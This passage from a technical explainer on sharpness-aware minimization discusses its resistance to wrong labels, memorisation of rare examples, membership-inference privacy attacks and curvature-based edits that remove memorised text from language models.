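| Error | 52.3% | 50.1% | 48.9% | 47.1% | 8.7% | 23.3% | 80.1% |

The original caption calls these figures accuracies, but they match the main results only as error rates. At a radius of ρ = 0.05, which Foret and colleagues recommend as a default for ordinary training, SAM had almost none of its benefit. Doubling the radius to 0.1 cut the error by 38 points, and increasing it to 0.5 left the network barely better than guessing. The choice of radius therefore matters a great deal, and Foret and colleagues had correct validation labels to choose it with.

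### More weight for examples the network already fits

Baek and colleagues, in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, look for the cause in how strongly each example influences training. With two classes, let t be the training label, +1 or −1, and let f(w, x) be the network's output, whose sign gives the predicted class. Define z = t·f(w, x), which is positive when the network agrees with the training label, whether or not that label is correct. With the logistic loss, an example pushes the weights in the direction

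−∇ℓ = t · σ(−z) · ∇f(w, x), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

The *logit term*, σ(−z), is the probability the network assigns to the class other than the training label. The *Jacobian term*, ∇f(w, x), measures how strongly the output responds to a change in each weight.

Early in training, z is close to 0 for every example, so all the logit terms are about 0.5. Most labels are correct, so the correct labels largely determine what the network learns. Suppose the network later gives correctly labelled examples z = 3 and similar examples with wrong labels z = −3. Their logit terms are then 0.047 and 0.953. Each wrong label has about 20 times the influence of a correct one, and the network starts to fit the wrong labels.

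Per-example SAM reduces this imbalance. In a linear model, where f(w, x) = w·x, the Jacobian term is just x, and moving the weights doesn't change it. The uphill move for an example lowers its z by C = ρ‖x‖, so SAM multiplies its influence by

σ(−z + C)/σ(−z) = (1 + e^z)/(1 + e^(z − C)).

Baek and colleagues prove that this factor grows with z whenever C is positive. For C = 1, it is about 2.51 at z = 3 and 1.03 at z = −3. The wrong label, at z = −3, then has about 8 times the influence of the correct one, at z = 3, instead of 20 times. Because the wrong label still has more influence, SAM slows the fitting of wrong labels in this example but doesn't stop it. The factor depends only on how well the network fits an example, so a rare example with a correct label and a high loss also gains little weight.

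The experiment used artificial data with 1,000 input dimensions and 500 training examples, 40% of which had wrong labels. The best test accuracy during training rose steadily as the perturbation radius ρ increased from 0 to 0.18. Ordinary SAM, which uses one perturbation for all the examples, gave little benefit unless the radius was extremely large. The shared perturbation tends to shift z most for the examples with the highest loss, so it doesn't reliably favour the ones the network already fits.

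With a very large radius, ordinary SAM ended training with a smaller Hessian trace but lower test accuracy. So flatness at the end of training doesn't explain this model's resistance to wrong labels.

### In deep networks, the gain comes from the Jacobian

The same reweighting occurs in deep networks, but it explains little of the benefit there. Baek and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, layer normalisation and no data augmentation. They compared per-example SAM with two hybrids, one calculating only the logit term at the perturbed weights and the other only the Jacobian term, all with a radius of 0.01.

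| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM, logit term only | 54.1% |
| SAM, Jacobian term only | 69.2% |
| Per-example SAM | 69.5% |

The Jacobian term alone gives almost all of the 17-point gain. Baek and colleagues analyse its effect in a network with two linear layers. The first layer turns the input x into activations h = Wx, and the second combines them into the output f = v·h. The slope of the output is h with respect to v and vxᵀ with respect to W, so each layer's slope depends on the other layer's weights.

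SAM's uphill move changes v by −ρth/J and W by −ρtvxᵀ/J, where J is the length of the whole slope. If we recalculate the two slopes after this move and multiply them by t, we get

- for v: th − (ρ‖x‖²/J)v;
- for W: (tv − (ρ/J)h)xᵀ.

Both expressions are then multiplied by the unperturbed logit term. The first part of each expression is the ordinary SGD step. The second part shrinks the last-layer weights v in one expression and the activations h in the other. This second part does not depend on the label t, so SAM shrinks v and h in the same way whether the label is right or wrong.

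Baek and colleagues suggest that this helps by keeping the network's outputs small. In the two-class case, if all outputs lie between −3 and 3, a wrongly labelled example can have at most e³ ≈ 20 times the influence of a correctly labelled one. If they lie between −1 and 1, the limit is about 2.7 times. Small outputs therefore keep correctly labelled examples influential even after the network has learned to classify them.

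Measurements on the ResNet-18 agree with this explanation. SAM reduced the size of the final activations and last-layer weights. At the same gap in training accuracy between correctly and wrongly labelled examples, SAM also left a much higher loss on the correctly labelled ones than SGD did.

### Can a simpler penalty do the same?

If small activations and last-layer weights are what matters, we can penalise them directly. Baek and colleagues trained with SGD on the objective

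L(w) + γₕ · (average of ‖h‖ over the examples) + γᵥ‖v‖²,

where h now stands for the activations in the last hidden layer and the two γs set the strength of the penalties. This needs no uphill move and only one gradient per step. It reached 60.8%, about half of the way from SGD to SAM.

When all the labels were correct, the penalty improved accuracy by about 1 point, while SAM still improved it by 8. So perhaps half of SAM's 17-point gain in this set-up is unrelated to wrong labels. The penalty's benefit is more specific to wrong labels, but it leaves a large part of SAM's effect unexplained.

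Weight decay has a similar effect in the linear model. As either SAM's radius or the strength of the decay grows without limit, the solution's direction approaches that of the average of tx over the training set, in which every example counts equally. However, SGD and SAM used the same weight decay in the deep-network experiment, so weight decay doesn't explain the gap between them. A larger learning rate didn't make SGD match SAM either.

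### Smaller steps towards the wrong labels

*Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (Luong, Nguyen and Tran, 2026) looks at individual weights instead of whole examples. It starts with a linear model and two examples of the same true class, one of them mislabelled. If the examples share a feature, they pull the weight on that feature in opposite directions.

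Suppose the model favours the true class by a score of 3 in both cases and the feature has a value of 1. With SGD, the net pull towards the wrong label is 0.953 − 0.047 ≈ 0.905. With SAM and C = 1, it is 0.982 − 0.119 ≈ 0.863, about 5% less. SAM increases both pulls, but it increases the pull towards the correct label more. If the model favours the true class by a score of only 1, the reduction is 18%.

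This is the change in the logit terms that Baek and colleagues describe, but for a single weight. Since the Jacobian term is constant in a linear model, the proof can't explain why that term matters so much in deep networks. For deep networks, we have to rely on Luong and colleagues' experiments, which trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with 50% wrong labels.

Throughout training, SAM shrank between 35% and 45% of the entries in the SGD gradient without changing their sign. Luong and colleagues compared these entries with the gradient from the mislabelled examples alone. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, rose to about 0.7 late in training. This may be only weak evidence that SAM picks out the entries responsible for fitting wrong labels, because the network already fits the correct labels by then and nearly the whole gradient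 could come from the wrong ones. In that case, a random 40% of the entries would have a similarity of about √0.4 ≈ 0.63.

Their other test is more convincing. They ran SAM but restored the shrunken entries to their SGD values. By the last pass, this version had fitted nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% for SAM, while both did about equally well on the correctly labelled training examples. So the shrinking matters, but restoring the entries also makes the steps larger, and the test doesn't show whether SAM has to shrink those particular entries or whether smaller steps elsewhere would help as much.

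The two accounts can both be right. Baek and colleagues identify the part of SAM's calculation that produces the gain, and Luong and colleagues describe a change in the final gradient, which combines the logit and Jacobian terms. The smaller steps could result from the changed Jacobian.

### Fitting wrong labels without losing accuracy

A network can fit wrong labels and still classify new examples well. *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that SAM can produce such a network in cases where SGD can't. Each input in the proof consists of several patches, like small pieces of an image. One patch contains a signal that indicates the class, and the others contain random noise. A small share p of the labels is wrong.

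The network has two layers and applies the same ReLU units to every patch. It can fit an example by learning the signal, which helps with new examples, or by learning that example's own random noise, which doesn't. Let μ be the signal, d the number of values in each patch, n the number of training examples, P the number of patches and σₚ the standard deviation of the noise. Under conditions that include a very large d, SGD fits the training data in both of the following cases:

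- if n‖μ‖⁴ is at least a constant times dP⁴σₚ⁴, its test error is close to p;
- if n‖μ‖⁴ is below a smaller constant times dP⁴σₚ⁴, its test error is at least p + 0.1.

The test labels contain the same share of errors, so p is the lowest test error any method can achieve. If the other quantities stay fixed, SGD needs a signal whose strength grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, d. With 10,000 times as many dimensions, the signal has to be 10 times as strong. A signal of constant strength is enough for SAM, apart from logarithmic factors.

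Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the early stages of training, when SAM limits how much the network learns from the random noise and gives it time to learn the signal. They prove this by tracking which ReLU units are active rather than by analysing curvature, because a unit learns from a patch only while it responds to that patch, and a tiny change in the weights can switch the response on or off.

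The theorem covers ordinary SAM, which gave little benefit in Baek and colleagues' linear model. It applies only to low noise rates, so it doesn't explain the results at 60% or 80% noise. At low rates, it shows that both methods reach a training loss close to zero, wrong labels included, and that SAM's advantage is in what else the network has learned by then. The accuracy tables can't distinguish this from an advantage gained by fitting fewer wrong labels.

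### Does SAM prevent the fitting or delay it?

In Baek and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, test accuracy peaked in the middle of training and then fell with both SAM and SGD. SAM's peak was higher because the network learned more of the correctly labelled examples before it started fitting the mislabelled ones. On Flowers102, however, a small dataset of flower photographs with 20% wrong labels, test accuracy didn't drop for either method even after the network had begun to overfit.

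Delaying the fitting of wrong labels for long enough can be as useful as preventing it, if training stops in time. In Luong and colleagues' experiments, SAM's protection was incomplete, but the network had fitted only about 30% of the wrong labels by the last pass. Foret and colleagues' score of 90.5% at 60% noise suggests that their network had also fitted few of the wrong labels. We can't tell from either result what would happen with much longer training.

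Since SAM mostly delays the fitting of wrong labels, the natural alternative is to stop SGD early. Baek and colleagues already allow for this by comparing the best test accuracy that each method reached at any point, and SAM is still 17 points ahead. In Xie and colleagues' study, which used data augmentation, label smoothing and a checkpoint chosen by validation accuracy, SAM led by between 3.5 and 7.5 points. Early stopping may therefore provide much of the benefit that SAM appears to have over fully trained SGD, with half the computation per step, but it doesn't replace SAM.

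If the errors are random, validation labels with the same errors can be used both to recognise the peak for early stopping and to choose SAM's radius. With 60% of the labels wrong, a network that is 90% accurate on the correct labels will agree with about 37% of the validation labels, and one that is 50% accurate will agree with about 23%, so the better network still scores higher. This fails when the errors follow a pattern that the network can learn, as when an attacker gives every image with a trigger the same wrong label. A network that has learned the pattern then scores better on validation labels that contain it.

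## Does a sharpness penalty reduce memorisation of rare examples?

Forgetting a rare example, unlike forgetting a wrong label, can lower test accuracy. SAM improves accuracy on unusual test images, but it also makes it easier to work out which examples a network was trained on. The researchers who found this concluded that SAM memorises rare examples more than SGD does, though their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that training examples become easier to identify.

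### Why rare examples are worth memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a network has to memorise some labels to be accurate, because real data have a long tail. A class such as "bird" contains a few common kinds of picture and many rare ones, which differ in species, pose and background. If a kind appears only once in the training set and nothing else in the data indicates its label, the network has to memorise that example to do well on others like it.

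Some of these single examples are useless because their kind will hardly ever come up again, but one example isn't enough to tell how rare its kind is. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, drawn from data in which 100 kinds each make up one in 10,000 examples and 1,000 kinds each make up one in a million. On average, about 37 of the first group and 10 of the second will appear exactly once in training. A network that memorises all 47 examples can handle the 37 more common kinds, which together make up 0.37% of new data, but it gains almost nothing from the other 10.

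Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of single examples the network fails to fit),

where τ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the example above, τ is about 0.79 in 10,000. Feldman also considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and failing to fit them costs about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

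The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a single example's label is more likely to be right than any other label, fitting it is the best policy, even though some such labels will be wrong. The argument doesn't apply to a mislabelled example with many similar, correctly labelled ones around it, since the model can learn the right label from those.

### Estimates from thousands of networks

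In symbols, the memorisation score of training example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, is

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when i is in the training set] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when i is left out],

where h is a trained network and the probabilities cover the randomness of training. Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 4,000 ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. Each image was therefore in about 2,800 of the training sets and missing from about 1,200. If 2,744 of the first group classify an image correctly (98%) and 300 of the second group do (25%), its score is 0.73.

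The influence of a training image on a test image is the same difference in probability, measured on the test image with the same networks.

Of the 50,000 training images, 18,099 had a memorisation score above 0.25. Those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of these test images, only one training image had an influence that large.

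Removing the training images in these pairs and retraining lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. Feldman's theory predicts this, because memorising a rare picture mainly helps with the few others like it.

Part of the effect comes from the way CIFAR-100 was collected. It contains many near-duplicates, and influences above 0.4 almost always came from these or from photographs taken together. But over 80% of the influences were smaller, and most of those pairs were separate photographs that looked alike. On ImageNet, the memorised images were only slightly more useful than average. Removing the 32% of training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

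### How to tell what a network was trained on

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether an example was in a network's training set. This can be a serious breach of privacy. If a network was trained on hospital records, for instance, the attack could reveal that someone was a patient. The simplest attack guesses that an example was in the training set if the network's confidence on it is above a threshold, because networks tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on.

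The likelihood-ratio attack also accounts for how hard each example is. The attacker trains other networks, some with the example and some without it, and records their confidence in the correct label. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group and checks which curve makes the target network's confidence more likely. If networks trained without a particular photo of a hairless cat usually give the correct label 20% confidence, then 90% confidence strongly suggests that the target network was trained on it. The same confidence on a photo of an ordinary tabby is only weak evidence, because networks trained without that photo would probably be confident too.

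Kim, Agiollo and colleagues (2026) ran this attack in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, using 256 random half-splits of the training data, so each image was in about half of the training sets. They also tried a weaker version in which the attacker's own networks never see the example being tested. The table gives percentages for SGD, then SAM. "Members" are examples from the training set.

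| Dataset and attack | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, full attack | 67.7 → 69.1 | 82.9 → 84.1 | 27.0 → 31.0 |
| CIFAR-100, weaker attack | 67.7 → 69.1 | 71.9 → 73.2 | 16.9 → 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10, weaker attack | 92.3 → 93.1 | 55.9 → 58.3 | 4.1 → 7.0 |
| Purchase-100 (shopping records), weaker attack | 76.5 → 77.4 | 53.4 → 54.2 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
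| Texas-100 (hospital records), weaker attack | 46.9 → 49.2 | 58.3 → 61.5 | 0.8 → 2.6 |

Random guessing would give an attack accuracy of 50%. The last column is more worrying for privacy because it shows how many members an attacker can identify while misclassifying only 0.1% of non-members as members. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, the full attack on CIFAR-100 would correctly identify 6,750 members with SGD and 7,750 with SAM, with 25 false positives in each case.

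The differences are modest but mostly in the same direction. Attacks using simple confidence thresholds also worked better against SAM on both sets of photographs, as they did against adaptive SAM. The exception is an attack that uses only the predicted labels for several related inputs, such as altered copies of an image. *On Memorization and Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim, Royset and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that switching from SGD to SAM lowered this attack's accuracy from 69.2% to 65.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 56.4% to 54.0% on CIFAR-10. On the hospital records, it rose from 63.6% to 66.3%. For photographs, the extra information that leaks under SAM therefore seems to be in the network's confidence more than in its choice of label.

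### Does seeking sharp minima protect privacy?

If flatness causes the leak, looking for sharp minima should reduce it. Kim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by minimising

L(w) − β · max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε), with β = 0.68 and ρ = 0.01.

The trace of the Hessian was about 1,557 with this objective, 308 with SGD and 84 with SAM. The best of the simple confidence-based attacks was 59.7% accurate with this objective, compared with 77.3% with SGD. Test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.1%.

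The privacy gain may come from sharpness or from a looser fit to the training data, and the experiment can't separate the two because its objective affects both. The objective is 0.32 times the ordinary loss minus 0.68 times the worst-case rise in loss, so it rewards sharpness more strongly than it penalises loss. The 2023 version of the study uses a rescaled form of the same objective and presents it partly as a way to keep the training loss above zero. A network that is less certain about its training examples leaks less information about them, whatever its sharpness.

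### Where SAM's extra accuracy comes from

Kim and colleagues also compared memorisation scores and found that the extra memorisation with SAM was mainly among uncommon but valid images with mid-range scores, rather than among the outliers and mislabelled images with the highest scores. They conclude that SAM is better at learning unusual patterns, while SGD relies more on the features that most members of a class share.

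To measure whether a CIFAR-100 test image depends on a few training images or on many, they take the influences of the 500 training images in its class, scale them to shares pⱼ that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. The entropy is 0 if one training image has all the influence and about 6.2 if all 500 have the same influence. For example, a test image of a white tiger has low entropy if it depends on one training image of another white tiger. They then sort the test images into five groups, from those with the lowest entropy to those that no single training image affects.

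In the 2023 version, SAM's gain over SGD was largest in the group with the lowest entropy and very small in the group that no single training image affects. Stochastic weight averaging showed the same pattern. So SAM helps most where test images depend on a few rare training images, but the way the groups are defined partly explains this. If leaving out a training image never changes the answer on a test image, nearly every network probably gets that test image right already, which leaves little room for improvement.

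Recalculating the groups with influences from SAM networks left about 58% of the test images in the same group. The number of test images that no single training image affects fell from 2,153 to 1,856. If the two sets of influences are comparable, this suggests that SAM makes more test predictions depend on individual training images.

### The variance argument

Kim and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the leak, using a linear model with more weights than training examples. Many weight vectors θ then fit the training data exactly. They represent ordinary training by the solution with the smallest ‖θ‖² and SAM by the solution with the smallest

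‖θ‖² + η θᵀΣθ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and η sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose the only training example has input (1, 1) and target 2, and the two input values are independent, with variances 4 and 1. The shortest solution is θ = (1, 1), and the penalised solution with η = 1 is about (0.57, 1.43). Both give exactly 2 on the training example, but on new inputs the standard deviation of the output is 2.24 for the shortest solution and 1.83 for the penalised one.

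This makes members easier to recognise. Suppose the outputs on training examples have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker labels any example with an output beyond ±2 a member. The attacker then identifies 4.6% of the members. If the outputs on unseen examples have a standard deviation of 0.8, the attacker mislabels 1.2% of them as members. If their standard deviation is 0.7, the attacker mislabels only 0.4% and still identifies 4.6% of the members. Kim and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a small enough penalty of this kind makes both the threshold attack and the likelihood-ratio attack more successful.

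The proof depends heavily on the choice of penalty. θᵀΣθ is the variance of the model's output on new inputs, so penalising it predictably reduces that variance. With squared error, the usual loss for a linear model like this one, the curvature is the same at every θ, so ordinary sharpness couldn't distinguish between the solutions. The argument shows how a method could leak more about its training data without fitting that data more closely. It doesn't show that SAM works this way in a deep network.

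### Is this more memorisation?

An attack can detect that a network was trained on an example even if the network hasn't memorised the label. Suppose a network always classifies a photograph of an ordinary tabby correctly, with 99.9% confidence if it was trained on the photograph and 95% if it wasn't. The memorisation score is zero because the answer never changes, but an attack can still use the difference in confidence to infer that the photograph was in the training set. The higher attack accuracy is therefore compatible with more memorisation, less, or no change.

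The generalisation gap gives a simple check on which of these is true, because Feldman shows that it equals the average memorisation score when both are averaged over random training sets. The first term of the score averages to training accuracy and the second to accuracy on examples the network hasn't seen. In the CIFAR-100 attack experiment, test accuracy was 67.7% with SGD and 69.1% with SAM. If both methods fitted all their training images, the average score is 0.323 for SGD and 0.309 for SAM. SAM then memorises slightly less on average by this definition, and any increase in the middle of the range must be offset by a decrease elsewhere. The average could only be higher with SAM if SGD's training accuracy was more than 1.4 points lower than SAM's.

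One possible reason Kim and colleagues found higher scores with SAM is that they took the SGD scores from Feldman and Zhang's public release instead of calculating them from matching networks. Feldman and Zhang used a different architecture and trained on 70% of the images, and their networks reached a test accuracy of 72.3%. With a perfect fit to the training data, that gives an average score of 0.277. Both the SAM networks in the attack experiment and the SGD networks trained alongside them would seem to memorise more than this. Feldman and Zhang did find similar scores across architectures, but the remaining differences closely followed the architectures' accuracy. Scores for SGD networks trained on the same half-splits would settle whether the mismatch explains the higher SAM scores.

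Kim and colleagues' theory is consistent with this check. In another linear model, they divide each class into a common kind and a rare kind with its own feature, and assume that the network fits every training example. They prove that a network that learns the rare feature more strongly does better on new examples of the rare kind, so its generalisation gap on that kind and the average memorisation score are both smaller. SAM can therefore learn rare kinds better, perhaps because it learns features more evenly, without memorising rare examples more.

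### Why SAM can resist wrong labels but keep rare examples

SAM's gains with wrong labels seem to conflict with its gains on rare images, since mislabelled and rare examples are both hard to fit. The perturbation radius doesn't explain the difference, because Kim and colleagues used ρ = 0.1, which was also the best radius in Foret and colleagues' search with 60% wrong labels.

A better explanation is how the example's label compares with those of similar training images. When researchers change labels at random, most of the wrong labels fall on ordinary images. A tabby labelled "dog" shares its features with thousands of correctly labelled cats, and training on those cats pushes the weights towards "cat". A hairless cat labelled "cat" has fewer similar images, but they don't systematically contradict its label. Kim and colleagues make the related argument, in the 2023 version, that resistance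 to arbitrary wrong labels doesn't rule out a weaker form of memorisation in small groups of unusual examples.

SAM mostly delays the fitting of wrong labels, and it may also delay the fitting of rare examples. This delay does little harm on correctly labelled data if training continues until the network fits nearly everything. On noisy data, however, the best results come from stopping before the network fits the wrong labels, and at that point it may not have fitted some rare examples either. The noise experiments measured average test accuracy, which could hide this problem.

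The hardest case is a mislabelled image with no close neighbours. Feldman's argument implies that nothing in the training set distinguishes it from a rare example with a correct label, so we shouldn't expect a sharpness penalty to stop the model memorising the mislabelled image while still letting it memorise the correctly labelled one.

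## Why can a memorised example be sharp while the average loss stays flat?

The training loss is an average, so a steep rise in the loss on one example barely changes it if thousands of other examples are unaffected. A network can therefore be at a flat minimum and still depend on precise weight settings for each example it has memorised. This limits what a sharpness penalty can do if it uses the average loss over a batch or a whole training set.

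### Sharpness around single examples

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss on one image bends when its pixels change slightly. To estimate this *input curvature* for an image x, they pick a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, move the image by a small step hv and calculate

‖∇ₓℓ(x + hv) − ∇ₓℓ(x)‖²,

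where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. A large value means that the slope changes quickly around x. They average the result over ten random vectors and over all the passes of training. This takes one network, while Feldman and Zhang needed thousands for their memorisation scores.

The images with the highest input curvature were mostly rare, ambiguous or mislabelled. To test curvature on known errors, Garg and colleagues changed some labels at random and trained networks that memorised them. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had higher curvature than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time. With 10% wrong, the figure was 92.9%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 90.9% to 84.3% with the same increase in wrong labels. With 10% of labels wrong, Confident Learning, a method designed to find label errors, did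 slightly better than curvature on both datasets.

Input curvature also revealed pairs of duplicate images in CIFAR-100 with different labels, such as "girl" and "baby". In a network trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 training images with the highest curvature belonged to such pairs.

The cosine similarity between input curvature and Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 already have a cosine similarity of 0.75, so 0.82 doesn't mean near-agreement. The chance level is lower for skewed lists like these, though, so the link is probably real. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proves an upper limit on memorisation that depends on input curvature and on how well the training method protects privacy. For diffusion models, which generate images, *Loss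 Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that curvature can show that a model has begun to memorise, but not how often it copies a particular image.

Curvature also depends on when in training it is measured. On CIFAR-100, the average input curvature of the training images rose until the network began to overfit, after about 20 passes, and then fell. The fall comes from the network's growing confidence, which lowers curvature with respect to both the pixels and the weights. The images with the highest memorisation scores had higher input curvature than the average in every pass that Garg and colleagues measured.

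### From pixels to weights

SAM perturbs the weights and leaves the pixels alone, so these results don't carry over to it directly. In a model with one weight w and one input x, the score is z = wx, and both kinds of curvature depend on how sharply the loss bends as z changes. If k is the second derivative of the loss with respect to z, then

- the curvature with respect to the input is kw²;
- the curvature with respect to the weight is kx².

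Suppose the loss depends on a weight w and an input x only through their product, and has curvature k with respect to that product. With w = 4 and x = 0.5, the curvature is 16k with respect to the input and 0.25k with respect to the weight. An example with a large k tends to be sharp in both senses, but the two measures can differ widely depending on the sizes of the weights and inputs. The same relationship holds for the first layer of a deep network, where pixels and weights affect the loss only through their product. Later layers are not related to the pixels in such a simple way.

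### Private directions fade in the average

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) accept from earlier work that single memorised examples are sharp, and they treat the difference between sharpness in inputs and in weights as unimportant for their argument. They point out that each memorised example is sharp along its own direction in weight space, so these directions look flat when the loss is averaged over many examples, while directions that many examples use stay curved.

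The curvature of the average loss along a direction is the average of the individual curvatures. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples. Along one direction, which we can call private, the loss on a single memorised example has a curvature of 50 and the other losses don't change. Along a shared direction, every example's loss has a curvature of 1. In the average loss, the curvatures are

- private direction: 50/10,000 = 0.005;
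- shared direction: 10,000/10,000 = 1.

Along the private direction, the curvature is 50 for the memorised example but only 0.005 for the average loss. By the ½hρ² formula, moving the weights by 0.05 in that direction raises the memorised example's loss by 0.0625 and the average loss by about 0.000006. Averaging reduces the curvature this much only when few examples use the direction. If 500 trigger examples shared a direction, each with a curvature of 50, the average curvature would still be 2.5.

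The private directions are better described as diluted than as cancelled. Merullo and colleagues write that they largely cancel, but the paper's curvature measure is never negative for any example, so there is nothing to cancel. This also means that private directions can add up. If each of the 10,000 examples had its own private direction of curvature 50, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian would still be 1, from the shared direction, but the trace would be 51. Memorisation can therefore dominate the trace while barely affecting the largest eigenvalue.

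### Estimating curvature in a large network

A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two matrices with a million entries each.

K-FAC approximates the *Fisher information matrix*, which equals the Hessian averaged over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. It can therefore be calculated without the true labels. Let a be the activations that enter a weight matrix and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the weights is then gaᵀ, which combines every output with every input. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

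A = average of aaᵀ, and G = average of ggᵀ.

If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then uvᵀ is a component of the weight matrix with an estimated curvature of λμ.

K-FAC assumes that the activations are independent of the output gradients and, as *AI Engram* (2026) explains, that the layers are independent of each other. The first assumption can hide the kind of pairing between activations and gradients that memorisation needs. Suppose half the examples have activation v₁ and gradient u₁, and the other half have v₂ and u₂. All four vectors have length 1, v₁ is perpendicular to v₂, and u₁ is perpendicular to u₂. The true curvature is 0.5 for the pairs u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ and zero for the mixed pairs u₁v₂ and u₂v₁, but K-FAC gives all four pairs a curvature of 0.25.

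### Removing the flat components

Merullo and colleagues use these estimates to edit a network after training. The edit works as follows:

1. Run the network on a sample of its training data (about 20 million tokens for a language model, where a token is a word or part of one) and calculate A and G for each weight matrix to be edited.
2. Find the eigenvectors of A and G, and rewrite the weight matrix W as a sum of components uᵢvⱼᵀ. The amount of each component is Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
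3. Rank the components by their estimated curvature λᵢμⱼ, and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total.
4. Set the remaining Cᵢⱼ to zero and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

For example, if G has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. Keeping at least 60% of the total requires only the first component, and keeping at least 75% requires the first two.

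They tested the edit on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights. In the first test, the model saw 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and had to reproduce the next 48 exactly. A second test used the last eight tokens of famous quotations, which had not been used to choose the settings. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

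| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recalled | Quotations recalled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet uses examples of the text to be removed to learn which weights to switch off. The curvature edit doesn't train on such examples, but Merullo and colleagues did use known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and what share of the curvature to keep (60%, in three layers).

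The last row weakens the case that curvature is essential. The SVD edit removes the smallest components of a weight matrix without measuring curvature, yet it reduced recall of quotations almost as much and had slightly better perplexity. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a model with 1 billion weights, where it reduced recall of the quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the SVD edit.

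The separation was also clearer in an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised, then applied the curvature edit to its first and last layers. The share of the images with randomised labels that received their memorised label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, while the share that received the correct label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The SVD edit removed the memorised labels equally well, but validation accuracy reached only 67.8%. A network trained without randomised labels scored 77.2%, so the curvature edit recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the randomised labels.

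An exact-recall test can overstate how much memorised text an edit has removed. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the edited language model's average exact match grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim that the edit fully removes memories, and they expect some could return with further training.

### What else the edit removes

A flat component is one that few examples use, whatever they use it for. The edit therefore damaged some abilities that people would want a language model to keep:

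| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same correct reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised such sums or whether precise calculation simply needs specialised components. The edit barely affected recall of common facts, but accuracy on the rare relation between a company and its chief executive fell by 78% relative to the unedited model. As with the hairless cat, the edit doesn't separate useful knowledge that rarely comes up from text the model recites.

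### A test without K-FAC

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, checked the idea with exact Fisher matrices for each layer of a small image classifier, ResNet-20. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained the network until it classified every image correctly. They then kept only the most curved directions of one layer's weights.

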